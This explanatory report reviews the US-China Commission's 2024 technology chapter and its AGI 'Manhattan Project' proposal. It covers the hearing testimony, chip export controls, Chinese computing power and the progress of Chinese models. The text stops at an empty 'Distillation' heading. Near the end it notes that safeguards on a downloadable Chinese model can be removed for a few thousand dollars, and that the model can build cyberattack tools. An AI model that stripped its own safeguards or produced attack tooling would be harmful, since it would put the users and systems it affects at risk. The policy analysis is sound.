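# The technology chapter behind the US-China Commission's 2024 call for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

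## The Commission, its AGI recommendation and the February 2024 hearing

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a bipartisan body that Congress created in October 2000. It studies how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security and reports to Congress every year. It cannot make law or run programmes, and Congress can ignore its advice. In November 2024, the Commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund an artificial general intelligence (AGI) programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. AGI is roughly AI that matches or exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks.

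The proposal is the first of the ten key recommendations in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). It is also the first recommendation in the report's Chapter 3, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which compares the two countries in AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The Commission says it based the chapter on a public hearing in February 2024, consultations with experts, and open source research. Only the hearing has a full public record, so it is the best source for what the commissioners had been told about AI before they made the proposal.

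### Who the commissioners were and how they work

Robin Cleveland chaired the Commission when the report came out, with Reva Price as vice chair. The other ten members were Aaron Friedberg, Kimberly Glas, Carte Goodwin, Jacob Helberg, Michael Kuiken, Leland Miller, Randall Schriver, Cliff Sims, Jonathan Stivers and Michael Wessel. All twelve approved the report. The Commission was smaller in February, when the front page of the hearing transcript listed seven commissioners, with Cleveland as acting chairman. Goodwin, Kuiken, Miller, Sims and Stivers were not on that list.

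A report cycle begins with hearings, each on a theme that informs a chapter. In 2024 the Commission held six, with 59 witnesses from government, business, universities and think tanks. Commissioners also travelled to Taiwan and Japan, visited three US military commands, and received classified and unclassified briefings from agencies and outside experts. Professional staff do much of the research. The 2024 staff list shows two teams of policy analysts, one for economics and trade and one for security and foreign affairs, and no separate team for technology.

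In the letter that sent the report to Congress on 19 November 2024, Cleveland and Price wrote that all 12 members had voted to approve it. The commissioners agreed on ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important. The letter mentions no votes on individual recommendations. The unanimous vote therefore shows that no member objected to the AGI proposal enough to reject the whole report, without showing that all 12 supported the proposal itself.

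### What the recommendation asks for

The Commission asked for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability, and it attached two specific measures.

One recommended measure is "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, with accompanying funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, but data centres take years to plan, power and build. With multiyear authority, an agency could commit to several years of purchases at once, and the company could use that commitment to borrow money and build. The original Manhattan Project also relied on private contractors, but the Army ran it and the government owned the plants. The Commission did not say whether the government would run the new project or own its facilities. It gave no budget, lead agency or deadline, and it set no conditions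 on safety or on the security of the resulting system.

The other measure is a "DX rating" for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can rate an order DO or DX. Suppliers must fill DO orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before both. A maker of chips, transformers or cooling equipment would therefore have to serve the AGI programme before its commercial customers and most of the military's other orders. The rating would redirect scarce goods without increasing their supply. The amount of disruption would depend on which "items" count, and the Commission did not list them.

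The definition of the goal is looser still. The Commission writes that AGI is "generally defined" as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but in the same sentence requires that they "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that did legal, scientific and clerical work as well as a competent person in each field would meet the first standard. To meet the second, it would have to beat the best living mathematician at mathematics, the best strategist at strategy, and so on through every occupation, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. The Commission cited no source for the definition. Congress could not tell from it when the programme had succeeded, or what would count as evidence that China was racing to build AGI, since a Chinese company could be working towards human-level assistants with no plan for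 anything beyond them.

### The hearing of 1 February 2024

Helberg and Wessel co-chaired the hearing, the first of the year's cycle, in a Senate office building in Washington. The Commission's agenda set out three panels of three witnesses each:

- "Risks of Chinese Information Technology Products in the United States", with Nazak Nikakhtar, Ivan Tsarynny and Jack Corrigan.
- "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum", with Jacob Stokes, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Edward Parker.
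- "China's Progress in Commercial Applications of Selected Emerging Technologies", with Ngor Luong, Michelle Rozo and Jeffrey Nadaner.

The word "race" thus appeared in the programme from the start, though it referred to military modernisation. The witnesses who spoke mainly about Chinese AI were Stokes, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Luong. Parker spoke on quantum technology, Rozo on biotechnology and Nadaner on batteries. The first panel dealt largely with Chinese hardware and apps such as TikTok.

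Helberg, who would tell Reuters that November that China was racing towards AGI, opened with an argument about national power. The Commission's transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), includes his spoken and written versions. He argued that because China has four times the American population, it could have four times the GDP and perhaps four times the military if it matched the United States in technology and productivity. He concluded that "parity means the West is losing" and that American policy should aim for dominance.

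Helberg's arithmetic holds only if the whole Chinese workforce reaches American productivity. A country can match its rival in AI models and still be much poorer per head, because most of its people work in farms, shops and factories where the models have changed little. His argument is a reason to worry about long-run convergence across an entire economy, but not a particular reason to race for one technology, unless that technology would itself raise productivity everywhere. His description of AI as "a factory for intelligence", able to "solve any puzzle", suggests he believed it would, but he did not develop the idea. Wessel's opening was more guarded. He wanted to know how AI was changing China's military capabilities, and he also asked that technology not become "a battlefield" that gets in the way of meeting human needs.

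### Stokes on the Chinese military

Stokes, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) hopes to do with AI and how much of it has happened. Chinese planners divide modernisation into three stages: mechanisation (modern equipment), "informatization" (linking that equipment in networks) and "intelligentization" (adding AI and other new technologies). Since 2020 the goal has been to advance all three together by 2027. Stokes said AI appeals to the PLA because its theory of war is to attack the links American forces depend on, such as satellites, communications and supply, and finding weak points in them during a battle means processing more data than people can handle.

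Stokes was much more cautious about results. China has a large drone industry, but its drones still depend heavily on human operators, and none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. He thought the PLA probably already used AI for some cyber and surveillance tasks and would adopt it next for maintenance, logistics and training. His evidence was public: speeches by Xi Jinping, the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power, a news report of an artillery-targeting test, and a 2021 study of 343 PLA equipment contracts that found seven areas of AI spending. Contracts show what an army wants to buy but are weak evidence of what works in the field, and the study predates ChatGPT. Stokes also listed obstacles the PLA could face, including foreign technology controls, a shortage of trained staff, rivalry between services, corruption, tight party control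 and the rising cost of maintaining older ships and aircraft.

He made five recommendations to the Commission:

- constrain Chinese AI for military and repressive uses, but narrowly enough to avoid self-defeating steps;
- build up American military AI, with thorough testing;
- shape international norms for its use;
- talk to Beijing about the risks, for instance about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons;
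- spend more on intelligence about what China can actually do.

Stokes told Wessel that AI had four ingredients: chips for computing power, algorithms, data, and the talent to bring them together. He thought China might gain some data, and perhaps algorithms, from Russia's experience in Ukraine. When Schriver asked what "bold action" would mean, Stokes returned to the same four ingredients. He supported the October 2022 chip export controls but accepted another person's description of them as "leaky". Smugglers supplied a black and grey market, Chinese users could rent computing power through the cloud, and China's own chipmaking was improving. Another hearing, in May 2024, covered technology controls.

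Friedberg pressed Stokes on the first recommendation, asking whether anyone could restrict only the military uses of AI if it resembles electricity. Stokes conceded that this was very hard, "if not impossible", particularly in China. He said it would be better to control what the United States could without damaging the companies that keep it ahead.

### Beauchamp-Mustafaga on influence operations

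Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, focused more narrowly on how the PLA might use generative AI to manipulate social media. He argued that the technology makes fake accounts cheaper, more numerous and more convincing. He drew mostly on Chinese-language articles in which PLA researchers discussed large networks of automated accounts, publicly available models with a built-in slant, and attacks on the reputations of foreign leaders.

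By 2019, Li Bicheng, a researcher with long PLA ties, had outlined a system that would write and distribute posts with little human help, roughly what language models later made possible. In 2021, PLA researchers trained models on the Twitter activity of 21 prominent American politicians, then used the models to predict how 20 senators and governors viewed China. Beauchamp-Mustafaga interpreted the 2021 project as groundwork for choosing whom to support or oppose in elections.

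He told the Commission that there was no direct evidence of the PLA using generative AI for influence operations. The articles showed interest in doing so, and reports from Microsoft and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, suggested that other Chinese actors had begun to experiment. In one article, researchers at a military electronics group estimated that Chinese companies were two to three years behind ChatGPT as of April 2023. He warned that this estimate might already be out of date.

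His most relevant point for the later AGI proposal was that the PLA "will not need the best models". He wrote that even the original ChatGPT would be more than adequate for its basic needs. If that is right, an American lead at the frontier would do little to prevent this harm. He recommended labels on AI-generated content, better detection, media-literacy training, a declassified intelligence assessment after the 2024 election, and talks with Beijing on a ban on state use. He also suggested an independent review of whether American information operations do more good than harm, because PLA writers cite them to justify their own.

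### Luong on money, chips and regulation

Luong, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described how China finances AI. Beijing's 2017 AI plan set a goal of global leadership by 2030, and the state supports it with research grants, subsidies and "guidance funds", which pool public and private capital. The government typically puts up the first 20 to 30 percent of a fund to draw in private investors. In practice, Luong said, the "private" investors are often state-owned companies and banks. Corruption and waste are common, and much of the money never reaches productive projects. By her calculation, fundraising fell 35 percent in 2022.

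Her assessment of Chinese AI was mixed. China led in research papers, citations and patents, and its technology companies worked widely with foreign researchers. But by one estimate the supply of AI workers met only a tenth of demand, and Chinese developers of large language models used Nvidia's chips more often than Chinese ones. She expected American export controls to hold back Chinese AI "at least in the short term" and to push Beijing harder towards self-sufficiency. Domestic regulation was also a burden. Draft rules on training data, for example, would have barred any source in which more than 5 percent of the material was "illegal and unhealthy information".

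In the version CSET published, Luong's first recommendation was for "accurate, evidence-based assessments of China's technological power". The others concerned American investment in Chinese AI. A draft Treasury rule covered only software "exclusively" for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and Luong wanted it to cover software intended even partly for such uses. When Price asked why, she said that developers build adaptable models and sell them for these uses as well as others. She also wanted a list of barred companies and closer coordination with allies. When Schriver asked whether any of this would have an effect, she replied that American capital was a very small share of the total and that the expertise and contacts that came with it mattered more. She added that adapting a commercial AI system for military use takes new data and further training, so it would be a long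 time before China did it well.

### What the witnesses could not see

Several commissioners wanted firmer answers than public sources could provide. Helberg asked whether the PLA was training models to target Americans. Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not point to any published research on this, but he would not have been surprised. Stokes thought it "prudent to assume" so and said that good open source information was lacking. Neither knew of any public estimate of PLA spending on "cognitive warfare", the Chinese term for contests over what an enemy thinks and believes. Despite the lack of evidence, Wessel said that "if we can think of it, they have thought of it" and that they were probably putting it into practice.

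That is a defensible rule for a military planner preparing for the worst, but it fails as a way of estimating what China is doing because it treats every American idea as a Chinese programme. Caveats could also get lost in short exchanges. Beauchamp-Mustafaga had said in his opening statement that treating the mind as a domain of war was not yet formal PLA doctrine, but he answered only "Yes" when Helberg asked whether the PLA saw cognitive warfare as a domain like land, air, space and sea.

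American planning has long assumed that the top leadership in Beijing makes China's military decisions, and Cleveland asked whether AI would shift control towards commanders in the field. Stokes saw two possibilities. A mid-level officer with a political commissar at his side might refuse to stake his career on a system that fails unpredictably, but leaders who distrust their officers might come to see AI as a way to decide everything from the top. Beauchamp-Mustafaga worried about the second outcome, since Xi had publicly disparaged his own officers and might accept a "magical AI system" as no worse than them. Cleveland then asked what signs would reveal such a change. Stokes said analysts were still working on that, because "we don't really know specific systems that are being fielded by the PLA".

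Neither "AGI" nor "general intelligence" occurs in the co-chairs' opening statements, the spoken testimony of Stokes, Beauchamp-Mustafaga or Luong, or the questions to the second panel. The closest anyone came was Stokes, who told Friedberg in answer to a late question that Chinese experts recognise the catastrophic risks people associate with AI in general. None of the three AI witnesses proposed a government programme to build more general AI. In their letter to Congress, Cleveland and Price gave examples of subjects covered in the year's private briefings, including Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese overhead surveillance, but did not mention AI among them.

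## Chips, export controls and computing power

The Commission begins its comparison of American and Chinese AI with hardware. It looks at chips, then each country's stock of computing power, then the cloud companies that rent that power out, and it puts the United States ahead in all three.

Training an AI model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, and a graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of those calculations at once. Chipmakers improve GPUs largely by fitting in more, smaller transistors. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, dominate the design of advanced AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. TSMC relies on specialised machines, above all lithography tools, which print circuit patterns with light. The Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography tools. China makes only about 1 percent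 of its lithography tools itself.

### How the controls work and where they fail

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send China advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts or the equipment for making advanced chips. Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at Commerce under President Obama, explained the logic in written testimony for the Commission's May 2024 *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field*. He wrote that older controls covered parts for a missile, while the new ones also cover the computer that designs the missile, the chips in that computer, the machines that make those chips, and the Americans who keep the machines running.

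The controls also reach goods that never pass through the United States. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, Washington can require a licence for a foreign-made item if American technology, software or equipment went into making it. Wolf wrote that this is true, at least in part, of every semiconductor. In October 2023 BIS added more types of chip and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines that year.

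Wolf thought the machine controls shared by all three countries would be "quite effective" at delaying advanced chipmaking in China. He was much less confident about the rest, because no other country had barred its citizens from servicing Chinese chip factories or its companies from supplying firms on the American blacklist. Foreign competitors could therefore replace American companies that had to withdraw. Foreign manufacturers could also redesign their products to avoid American parts. He told the commissioners that controls lose their effect at different speeds: "Sometimes it's 20 years, sometimes it's two days." Allied officials and businesspeople he met at conferences often did not accept the security case at all. One view he reported was "North Korea is a threat. China is a market."

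Peter Harrell of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace was more positive. In his written statement, *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell* (2024), he said the chip controls had the "hallmarks" of a successful strategy because they had a clear aim and covered products that China could not easily make. He saw their repeated revision as a strength, since officials could close gaps as they found them. But he also showed how slow revision helps the target. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, stockpiled Western chips before the 2020 controls against it took effect, and Chinese chipmakers hurried to buy machines before the Japanese and Dutch rules began. He added that no control can keep China from getting a technology that "China simply invents first".

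Giovanna Cinelli, of George Mason University's National Security Institute, thought the repeated revisions were the problem. BIS had issued a rule in October 2022, rewritten it a year later and corrected it in April 2024, and companies had to rework their compliance each time. She also counted at least 15 official definitions of artificial intelligence. Exporters have to classify a product before they can tell whether it needs a licence, so unclear terms lead to misclassification. Kuiken, drawing on his time as a Senate aide, added that BIS lacked the people, money and technology for the job.

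The Commission expected the chip controls to help preserve the American lead in computing power. Washington has since loosened one of the main ones. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced AI chips to China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, since 15 January BIS has decided case by case on chips such as Nvidia's H200, provided that the exporter certifies there is enough supply for American buyers, has the chips tested in the United States, and meets conditions on customers and remote access. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by a data-centre contractor, also lists a 25 percent tariff and a cap on volume. Case-by-case review does not guarantee any sale, and Cinelli had told the commissioners that the old presumption did not mean every application failed. Still, the H200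 is a newer and better chip than any the Commission discussed, so a Chinese company that could buy it under licence could close part of the gap described in the report.

### China's own chipmaking

The Commission relied on an August 2024 estimate of China's position by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF estimated that Chinese companies were "around five years behind" the leaders in high-volume manufacturing of leading-edge logic chips, which do the calculating. Chinese companies also trailed in memory chips and chipmaking equipment. The focus on volume matters because a company can make a few good chips long before it can make a million at a reasonable price.

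China had spent heavily to close the gap. The Economist Intelligence Unit estimated in March 2024 that state-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion since 2014. In May 2024 a national chip fund raised another $47.5 billion, which the Commission noted would bring the total to $197.5 billion if all of it was new money. Luong had told the commissioners in February how much state technology funding goes to waste. China also imported $42.5 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2023, almost $15 billion more than Taiwan, the next largest buyer. It imported a further $26 billion in the first seven months of 2024. Some of these purchases were probably the stockpiling that Harrell described.

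The Commission concluded that China, on its own and with current technology, was "not likely to catch up at scale" in high-end AI chips. The main reason was yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Without the newest lithography machines, a Chinese factory has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, and each pass can introduce defects. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 60 chips. If 48 of them work, each costs about $208. If only 12 work, each costs about $833, and the factory needs four times as many wafers to fill the same order. Subsidies can cover the extra cost, but processing more wafers also takes more machines, which subsidies cannot easily supply.

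The Commission added that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the chips that the commercial market does. Low chip output would therefore hold back a Chinese company trying to train the largest models much more than it would the PLA. This suggests that the chip gap gave the United States some protection in a race for AGI, which would presumably need the most computing power, but less against the military uses that most worried the commissioners.

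The controls may also have strengthened the industry they were meant to slow. The Commission itself wrote that they had spurred China's chip companies to develop faster, and Wolf had heard the same complaint overseas. ITIF (2025) went further in a study of Huawei, arguing that American pressure had made the company a stronger competitor while costing American suppliers $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. But Beijing had wanted its own chip industry well before the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates the national semiconductor policy to 2014, five years before the first restrictions on Huawei. The controls helped Huawei by giving Chinese buyers a reason to accept worse domestic chips, but they also denied its manufacturers the machines to make better ones.

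### Huawei's Ascend chips and the software around them

Huawei's Ascend 910B was the Commission's main example of Chinese progress. Wang Tao, a Huawei executive, claimed that it reached up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in training large language models and beat the A100 by 20 percent in some other tests. Even by Huawei's account, then, the chip was only roughly level with one Nvidia had released in 2020. Sources quoted by Reuters said it matched Nvidia in raw computing power but lagged in actual performance.

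CSET compared the 910B with Huawei's earlier 910 and attributed only 75 percent of the theoretical maximum gain to better hardware. It also found that the newer chip had fewer active processing cores, probably because of poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC, the Chinese company that makes it. Switching off faulty cores lets a manufacturer sell a chip it would otherwise throw away. By August 2024 Huawei was preparing a successor, the 910C, which it said was comparable to Nvidia's H100, but production was running late.

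Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China (Investing.com's *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025)). According to the Commission, OpenAI, Google and Meta were already building systems with tens or even hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips in 2024. Huawei's entire 2025 output would have equipped only a few such systems, and with weaker chips. Kessler was defending the export controls, so he had a reason to stress their success, but he also warned against complacency because China was investing huge sums to make more chips.

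Advanced packaging joins several small chips into one unit, so a defect ruins a small chip instead of a large one. SCSP, an American technology-policy group, thought Chinese progress in packaging could help offset SMIC's poor yields.

Chips are also only the bottom layer of what engineers call the AI stack. The Commission set Huawei's version beside the one built around Nvidia:

| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei |
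|---|---|---|
| Chips | A100, H100 | Ascend series |
| Software that drives the chips | CUDA | CANN |
| Framework for building models | PyTorch | MindSpore |
| Examples of models and applications | ChatGPT, Tesla's self-driving software | Pangu, Zidong Taichu |

Nvidia's column includes PyTorch, which is open source, and ChatGPT, which belongs to OpenAI. Both work best with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's advantage comes from CUDA, which it has developed since 2004. Programmers learn CUDA because most AI chips are Nvidia's, and companies then buy Nvidia's chips because their programmers and code depend on CUDA. The Commission called this a "flywheel" and thought Huawei was trying to build its own.

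By mid-2023 Huawei claimed 1.8 million developers for Ascend and CANN, twice as many as a year earlier, compared with four million for CUDA. It also said that nearly half of China's large language models were trained on its system. That figure counts a small experiment the same as a model that took months and thousands of chips to train, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Meanwhile, Chinese programmers complained of bugs in CANN.

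Huawei's recovery in smartphones was the Commission's best argument for taking the company seriously, but that success had not carried over to the software for its Ascend AI chips. American restrictions in 2019 cut Huawei off from Google's apps and the licensed version of Android. Five years later its replacement, HarmonyOS, ran on more than 900 million devices. Huawei could build a phone system for its large home market and use its existing customers to attract app developers, but an AI chip has to compete on speed and supply, where Huawei is weakest. The journal American Affairs reported that HarmonyOS had gained broad traction, but that Huawei was struggling to build a good software environment for Ascend.

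### Counting computing power

The Commission had to use China's own figures for national computing power. In October 2023, Chinese ministries set a target of raising the total from 197 EFLOPS (197 quintillion calculations per second) to 300 by 2025, an increase of about 50 percent. One ministry claimed that China ranked second to the United States but gave no American figure.

A total in EFLOPS means little without the precision of the calculations. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, but at only 19.5 trillion in standard 32-bit arithmetic. A total of 300 EFLOPS is therefore about one million A100s at 16-bit precision, but more than 15 million at 32-bit. The Commission did not say which precision the ministries used. A national total also overstates the computing power available to train one large model, because the chips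 have to work closely together and many of China's are scattered across separate data centres. The target shows that Beijing wanted more computing power, but it is weak evidence of how much Beijing could bring to a single AI project.

American companies were buying vast numbers of chips with their own money. At the May hearing, Kuiken asked Harrell where another large federal technology programme should spend. Harrell guessed that technology companies and venture investors were putting $100 billion to $300 billion a year into AI, and doubted that the government should add five or ten billion for applied development. He preferred to spend public money on fundamental research. Six months later, the Commission asked Congress to fund leading AI and data-centre companies. The Commission did not address Harrell's objection in its report, although the DX rating would help those companies get priority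 for scarce equipment, which money alone may not secure.

The United States also led in cloud computing, which is renting out computing power over the internet. Amazon had 32 percent of the world market, Microsoft 23 percent and Google 12 percent, or 67 percent together. Alibaba had 4 percent, and Tencent and Huawei 2 percent each. These shares cover all cloud services, including ordinary storage and websites, so they are only a rough guide to who has the most AI chips.

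The Commission also counted the Chinese companies' overseas "availability zones", or clusters of data centres. It listed 33 for Huawei, 28 for Alibaba and 22 for Tencent. It gave the total as 81, but the three numbers add up to 83, an error that does not affect its argument. Of these zones, 28 were in Southeast Asia, and another 12 of Huawei's were in Mexico and South America.

China was shifting data centres west, where power is cheaper. Most of its data centres are in the east, where electricity is expensive and grids are strained, while western regions such as Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and Guizhou have cheap energy and land. Under a plan called "Eastern Data Western Computing", companies build in the west and a national network shares out the capacity. By June 2024 the government had invested about $6.2 billion, and other investors more than $28.4 billion. The Commission expected Chinese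 data centres to use about 380 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from roughly 200 in 2024. Distance adds a delay, which matters for a chatbot answering a user but much less for training a model over several weeks. The plan therefore suits AI training well, if China can get enough chips.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use chips in data centres abroad by sending in data over the internet, so nothing that export controls traditionally cover enters China. Stokes had mentioned this gap in February, and the Commission added examples. The voice-recognition company iFlytek, on the American blacklist since 2019, had been renting Nvidia A100s. In Australia, a company with backers from Dubai and the United States set up a cloud service using H100s, partly for Chinese customers. One of its executives told the *Wall Street Journal* that there was both demand and profit.

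The Commission listed four partial remedies:

- The existing chip controls also applied to Chinese companies operating abroad, so these could not simply buy chips for a foreign data centre of their own. They could still rent from someone else.
- A rule on "U.S. persons" could stop American cloud companies from knowingly helping with certain security threats, but it did not bind foreign ones.
- Officials could press companies that wanted advanced chips to turn away Chinese customers, case by case.
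- Proposed "know your customer" rules would make American cloud companies check who their foreign customers were and report when they trained large models.

No law then gave the government general power over cloud services that use American technology. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried a broader approach with the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the rule, the administration expected cloud providers, among other things, to ask some foreign customers whether they planned to export the models they trained, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

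That left companies unsure what still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that Chinese-owned firms abroad still needed licences for advanced chips, a requirement it had introduced in November 2023 (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). But Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* notes that data centres which had received chips without the right licence could keep using them until further notice.

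A rule aimed at remote access came into force on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts. A data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule therefore controls the chips according to who will use them, rather than controlling the rental itself. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The first four are in Southeast Asia, where the Commission had found that Chinese cloud companies were concentrating. A further change makes it harder for chip factories to treat an unapproved designer's product as exempt from the controls.

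BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

On paper, the rule closes much of the gap the Commission described. It covers foreign data centres as well as American ones and does not depend on informal pressure. Its effect will depend on how officials interpret "significant" and on whether BIS has the staff to check who is using chips in thousands of buildings abroad. Chinese developers can also get American technology without renting chips, such as by downloading open models or distilling closed ones.

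## Chinese AI models, data, talent and military use

The Commission found that the United States led the world in AI models in 2024, but it could not say by how much. It quoted analysts who called assessing models "an art, not a science". The estimates it collected ranged from rough equality to China being at least two years behind.

### How the Commission judged Chinese models

The first Chinese answers to ChatGPT went badly. In March 2023 Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in what looked like a live demonstration, but halfway through he admitted that it was a recording. Ernie and a rival from Alibaba also wrote worse code than ChatGPT. In February 2024 more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the *New York Times* that Chinese companies were at least a year behind. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in April that the lag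 was at least two years. Yet by June the National Bureau of Asian Research's *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* judged that, by some metrics, Ernie Bot and GLM-4, from the Beijing company Zhipu, had reached a similar level to OpenAI's GPT-4.

Part of this disagreement is about dates. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a Chinese company that matched it by June 2024 was up to 15 months behind, which fits the engineers' estimate. The analysts warned that the comparison would soon change because better American models were on the way.

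The rest comes from what each source measures. Engineers who use models every day notice failures that no test covers, but they can give only an impression, not a precise figure. Tsai did not name a test, and an executive may have commercial reasons to overstate or understate his company's progress. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, are easier to check, but the result depends on the questions. In June 2023 Baidu claimed that its Ernie 3.5 model had beaten ChatGPT and GPT-4 on more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. On a separate test from a group of American universities, the same model scored below both. Developers can also train a model on questions like those in a test, which raises the score more than the underlying ability.

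Counting models was even less useful. The brokerage CLSA estimated in September 2023 that China had 40 percent of the world's large language models and the United States had 50 percent. Li said in July 2024 that China had too many models and that they wasted computing power, which Chinese companies were already short of.

### Censorship and open models

The Commission thought censorship might hold Chinese models back. Regulators make companies pass a security review and take responsibility for whatever their chatbots write. A company has to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model gives "safe" answers. It also submits 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Stanford researcher Xu Chenggang argued that restrictions throughout a model's design must limit its ability.

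The testing takes time and money, and a chatbot that avoids politics is less useful for questions about history or current affairs. But forbidding political questions does not stop a model from improving at mathematics or programming, and the Commission cited no test in which censorship had lowered a score. Xu was commenting on the first Chinese chatbots in 2023. The Commission also described the regulators' draft of April 2023. The final rules, in force since that August, exempt models that companies do not offer to the public in China. Any burden from censorship has not kept Chinese companies from the front in at least one valuable skill. By mid-2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

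The Commission's other argument was that American open models were helping China catch up. Anyone can download an open model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and build on them. OpenAI cut off users in China in July 2024, but a company that has published its weights cannot take them back. The *New York Times* had reported that Chinese companies relied "almost entirely" on underlying American systems, and a dozen technologists at Chinese companies credited open-source technology for the country's fast progress. The Commission also gave the usual arguments for open models, such as faster innovation and easier inspection for security flaws, and did not recommend restricting them.

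Two years later, American companies also depend on Chinese models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported that American businesses, from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, were increasingly adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American systems. The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that the United States had no open model that could compete on both price and performance. They also noted that much of the use was hard to trace, since a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product.

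### The gap since DeepSeek

In January 2025, two months after the Commission's report came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek reported scores close to those of o1, which OpenAI had first released four months earlier. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto adviser, said that since DeepSeek's launch the United States had been "only maybe three to six months ahead" in models (Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*).

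The Commission was therefore right about who led, but its longest estimates of the lead came from February and April 2024 and were out of date when it published them. By August, *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (Omaar, 2024), an ITIF study, had called the two countries "neck and neck" on generative AI.

Measurements from 2026 show Chinese models trailing American ones by a small and shrinking margin on general benchmarks. ChinaTechNews reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open-source software, concluded that Chinese open models were four months behind the American frontier (Tom's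 Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

The percentage gap between two models' test scores can make the models look closer than they are. If one model gets 97 percent of a test right and another 94 percent, the scores are about 3 percent apart, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes. As models approach full marks on an old test, the gap shrinks even if the leader's advantage on harder work is still growing. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it depends less on any one test. But outsiders can only compare the models they can use, so no public measure covers models that companies haven't released.

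Kimi K3 shows how much the gap between Chinese and American models depends on the skill tested. The Beijing company Moonshot released the model in July 2026 and claimed that it was comparable to the best American ones. Analysts thought it could narrow the gap to within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow there, called it probably the best Chinese model and the best open model from any country. But in American and British government tests of cyberattack ability, K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

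Even that result was soon outdated. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model withheld from general release five months earlier as too dangerous. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner concluded that it was no longer safe to assume China was six months behind in cybersecurity. Their own example implies a lag of about five months, so the gap had narrowed less than their wording suggests. The more serious difference is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

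### Distillation

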